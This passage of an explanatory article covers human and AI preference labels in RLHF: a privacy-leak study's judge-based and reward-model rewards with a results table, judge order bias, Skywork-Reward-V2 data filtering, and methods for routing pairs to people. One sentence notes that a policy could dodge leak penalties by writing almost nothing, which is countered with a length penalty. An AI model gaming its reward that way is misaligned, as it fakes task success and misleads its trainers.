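Annotators flagged omissions in only 16.5% of messages, so two people marking at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time. The annotators hadn't seen the files and records available to the agent. They mostly noticed an omission when the other message contained the missing fact, and would probably not have noticed when a fact was missing from both messages.

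Tamber and colleagues turned the labels into two kinds of reward. In both, the policy writes four messages for a scenario, and a model scores each one against each of the other three, from −2 to +2. A message's reward is the average of its three scores, so scores of +2, +1 and 0 give a reward of 1.

One reward uses a judge, which is a copy of the policy from before training. Its prompt contains the two original messages and every annotator's choice, flags and reasons. If an annotator wrote that the funder didn't need the bank balance, the judge could apply that note to a new email that mentioned the balance in different words.

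The other uses a reward model that the researchers trained to predict annotators' choices and leak flags. They then used it to score new messages without giving it any annotations. They didn't train it on the omission flags, because there were too few, or on the written reasons.

A policy could avoid leaks by writing almost nothing, so the researchers also penalized messages shorter than half the average length of the two originals. If the originals averaged 100 words, a 25-word message would lose 2 points.

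The table shows results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B. Judging by their names, it and Qwen3-4B are the smallest of the three policies. The table also includes an older method that rewards a policy for using required phrases and avoiding forbidden ones.

| Reward | Leaks | Omits | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Matching listed phrases | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
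| Trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge that reads the annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The judge also produced the highest share of messages with neither fault for the two other policies. It reduced leaks about as much as the trained reward model did here, but did not increase omissions. GPT-5.5, which had none of this training, avoided both faults 63.2% of the time.

The annotations clearly mattered, because the same judge without them made the policy worse. But the experiment doesn't show that reading labels works better than training on them, since only the judge had the omission flags and the written reasons. The researchers also didn't test each kind of label separately, so it's unclear whether the flags or the reasons contributed more.

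The reasons may have been more useful here than in Nvidia's experiment because the judge could read what people had said about the same scenario instead of learning to write reasons itself. The method's main limitation is that it needs these human annotations for every scenario used in training, whereas a trained reward model can score new ones.

Two stronger models evaluated the results. They also read the annotations, so they may have favored the policy whose training judge had used the same annotations. The trained policies did improve on two outside benchmarks, although models had generated the labels for those benchmarks.

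### What people still label

For PrivacyAlign, models invented the scenarios, wrote the messages and selected the pairs, while human annotators decided what counted as a leak. The annotators' labels made model judges more reliable. When four judges were given the annotations, their average kappa with one another on leaks rose from 0.47 to 0.71. On 30 pairs that the researchers had carefully labeled themselves, the judges' average kappa with the researchers rose from 0.45 to 0.54 when the judges were given annotations for the other message in the pair. The annotators' majority label had a kappa of 0.62 with the researchers.

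It is harder to find out how commercial developers divide the work. Lambert writes in his online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance between human and AI preference labels in the latest models is unknown. Many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or existing reward models instead of collecting human labels. One reason is cost, since even a smaller contract can come to about $500,000. Another is timing, because comparisons are most useful when the responses come from a recent version of the model, but a typical contract delivers the comparisons over six weeks.

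Lambert says developers now also use people to write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Project Lily shows that OpenAI still paid people to compare ordinary chat responses in 2026, though mostly on tone and style.

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, fewer than 20 trained annotators checked 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week over about nine months, and models then selected and labeled tens of millions more. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data had almost no effect. Filtering the data improved performance, most of all in the automated stage. These results suggest that careful selection matters more than volume, but they don't separate the value of the human checks from that of the automated ones.

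Developers also have to control for weaknesses in model judges. Jha found that three model judges reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two responses swapped places. Another test changed only one judge's answer format, and its judgments matched on just 47% of 500 items. Tamber and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which removes the effect of order but doubles the number of judgments.

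Instead of choosing between people and models, a developer can decide pair by pair. The creators of MultiPref, the dataset with both crowdworkers and experts, proposed this in *Hybrid Preferences*, which describes a way to learn which comparisons should go to people and which to a model. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, built on the idea by estimating how wrong a cheap model's label is likely to be:

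$$s = \mu\,(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)\,p^2$$

Here *p* is the cheap model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers response A, and μ is the average estimate from three other models. If all four models give 90%, *s* is 0.09. If the cheap model gives 90% but the others average 40%, *s* is 0.49, and labeling the pair is a much better use of a person's time. The method can also give priority to people whose preferences the models predict badly, or to the group that matters most to the application.

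When simulated users with synthetic preferences supplied 20% of the labels, the trained policies recovered 75–86% of the difference in accuracy between using only model labels and using only correct ones. This test therefore doesn't show how well the method would work with real annotators.

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, address the related problem of how to divide a fixed budget between correct labels and pairwise preferences. They prove their method is optimal as the amount of data grows. But the method is designed for estimating statistics about a dataset, and it isn't clear how well the result would carry over to training a chat model.

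Routing pairs by disagreement between models misses errors that the models share. If all four models gave the false ibuprofen answer a 95% chance of winning, *s* would be only 0.05, and the pair would probably never reach a pharmacist. A developer can guard against this by also sending experts a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree.
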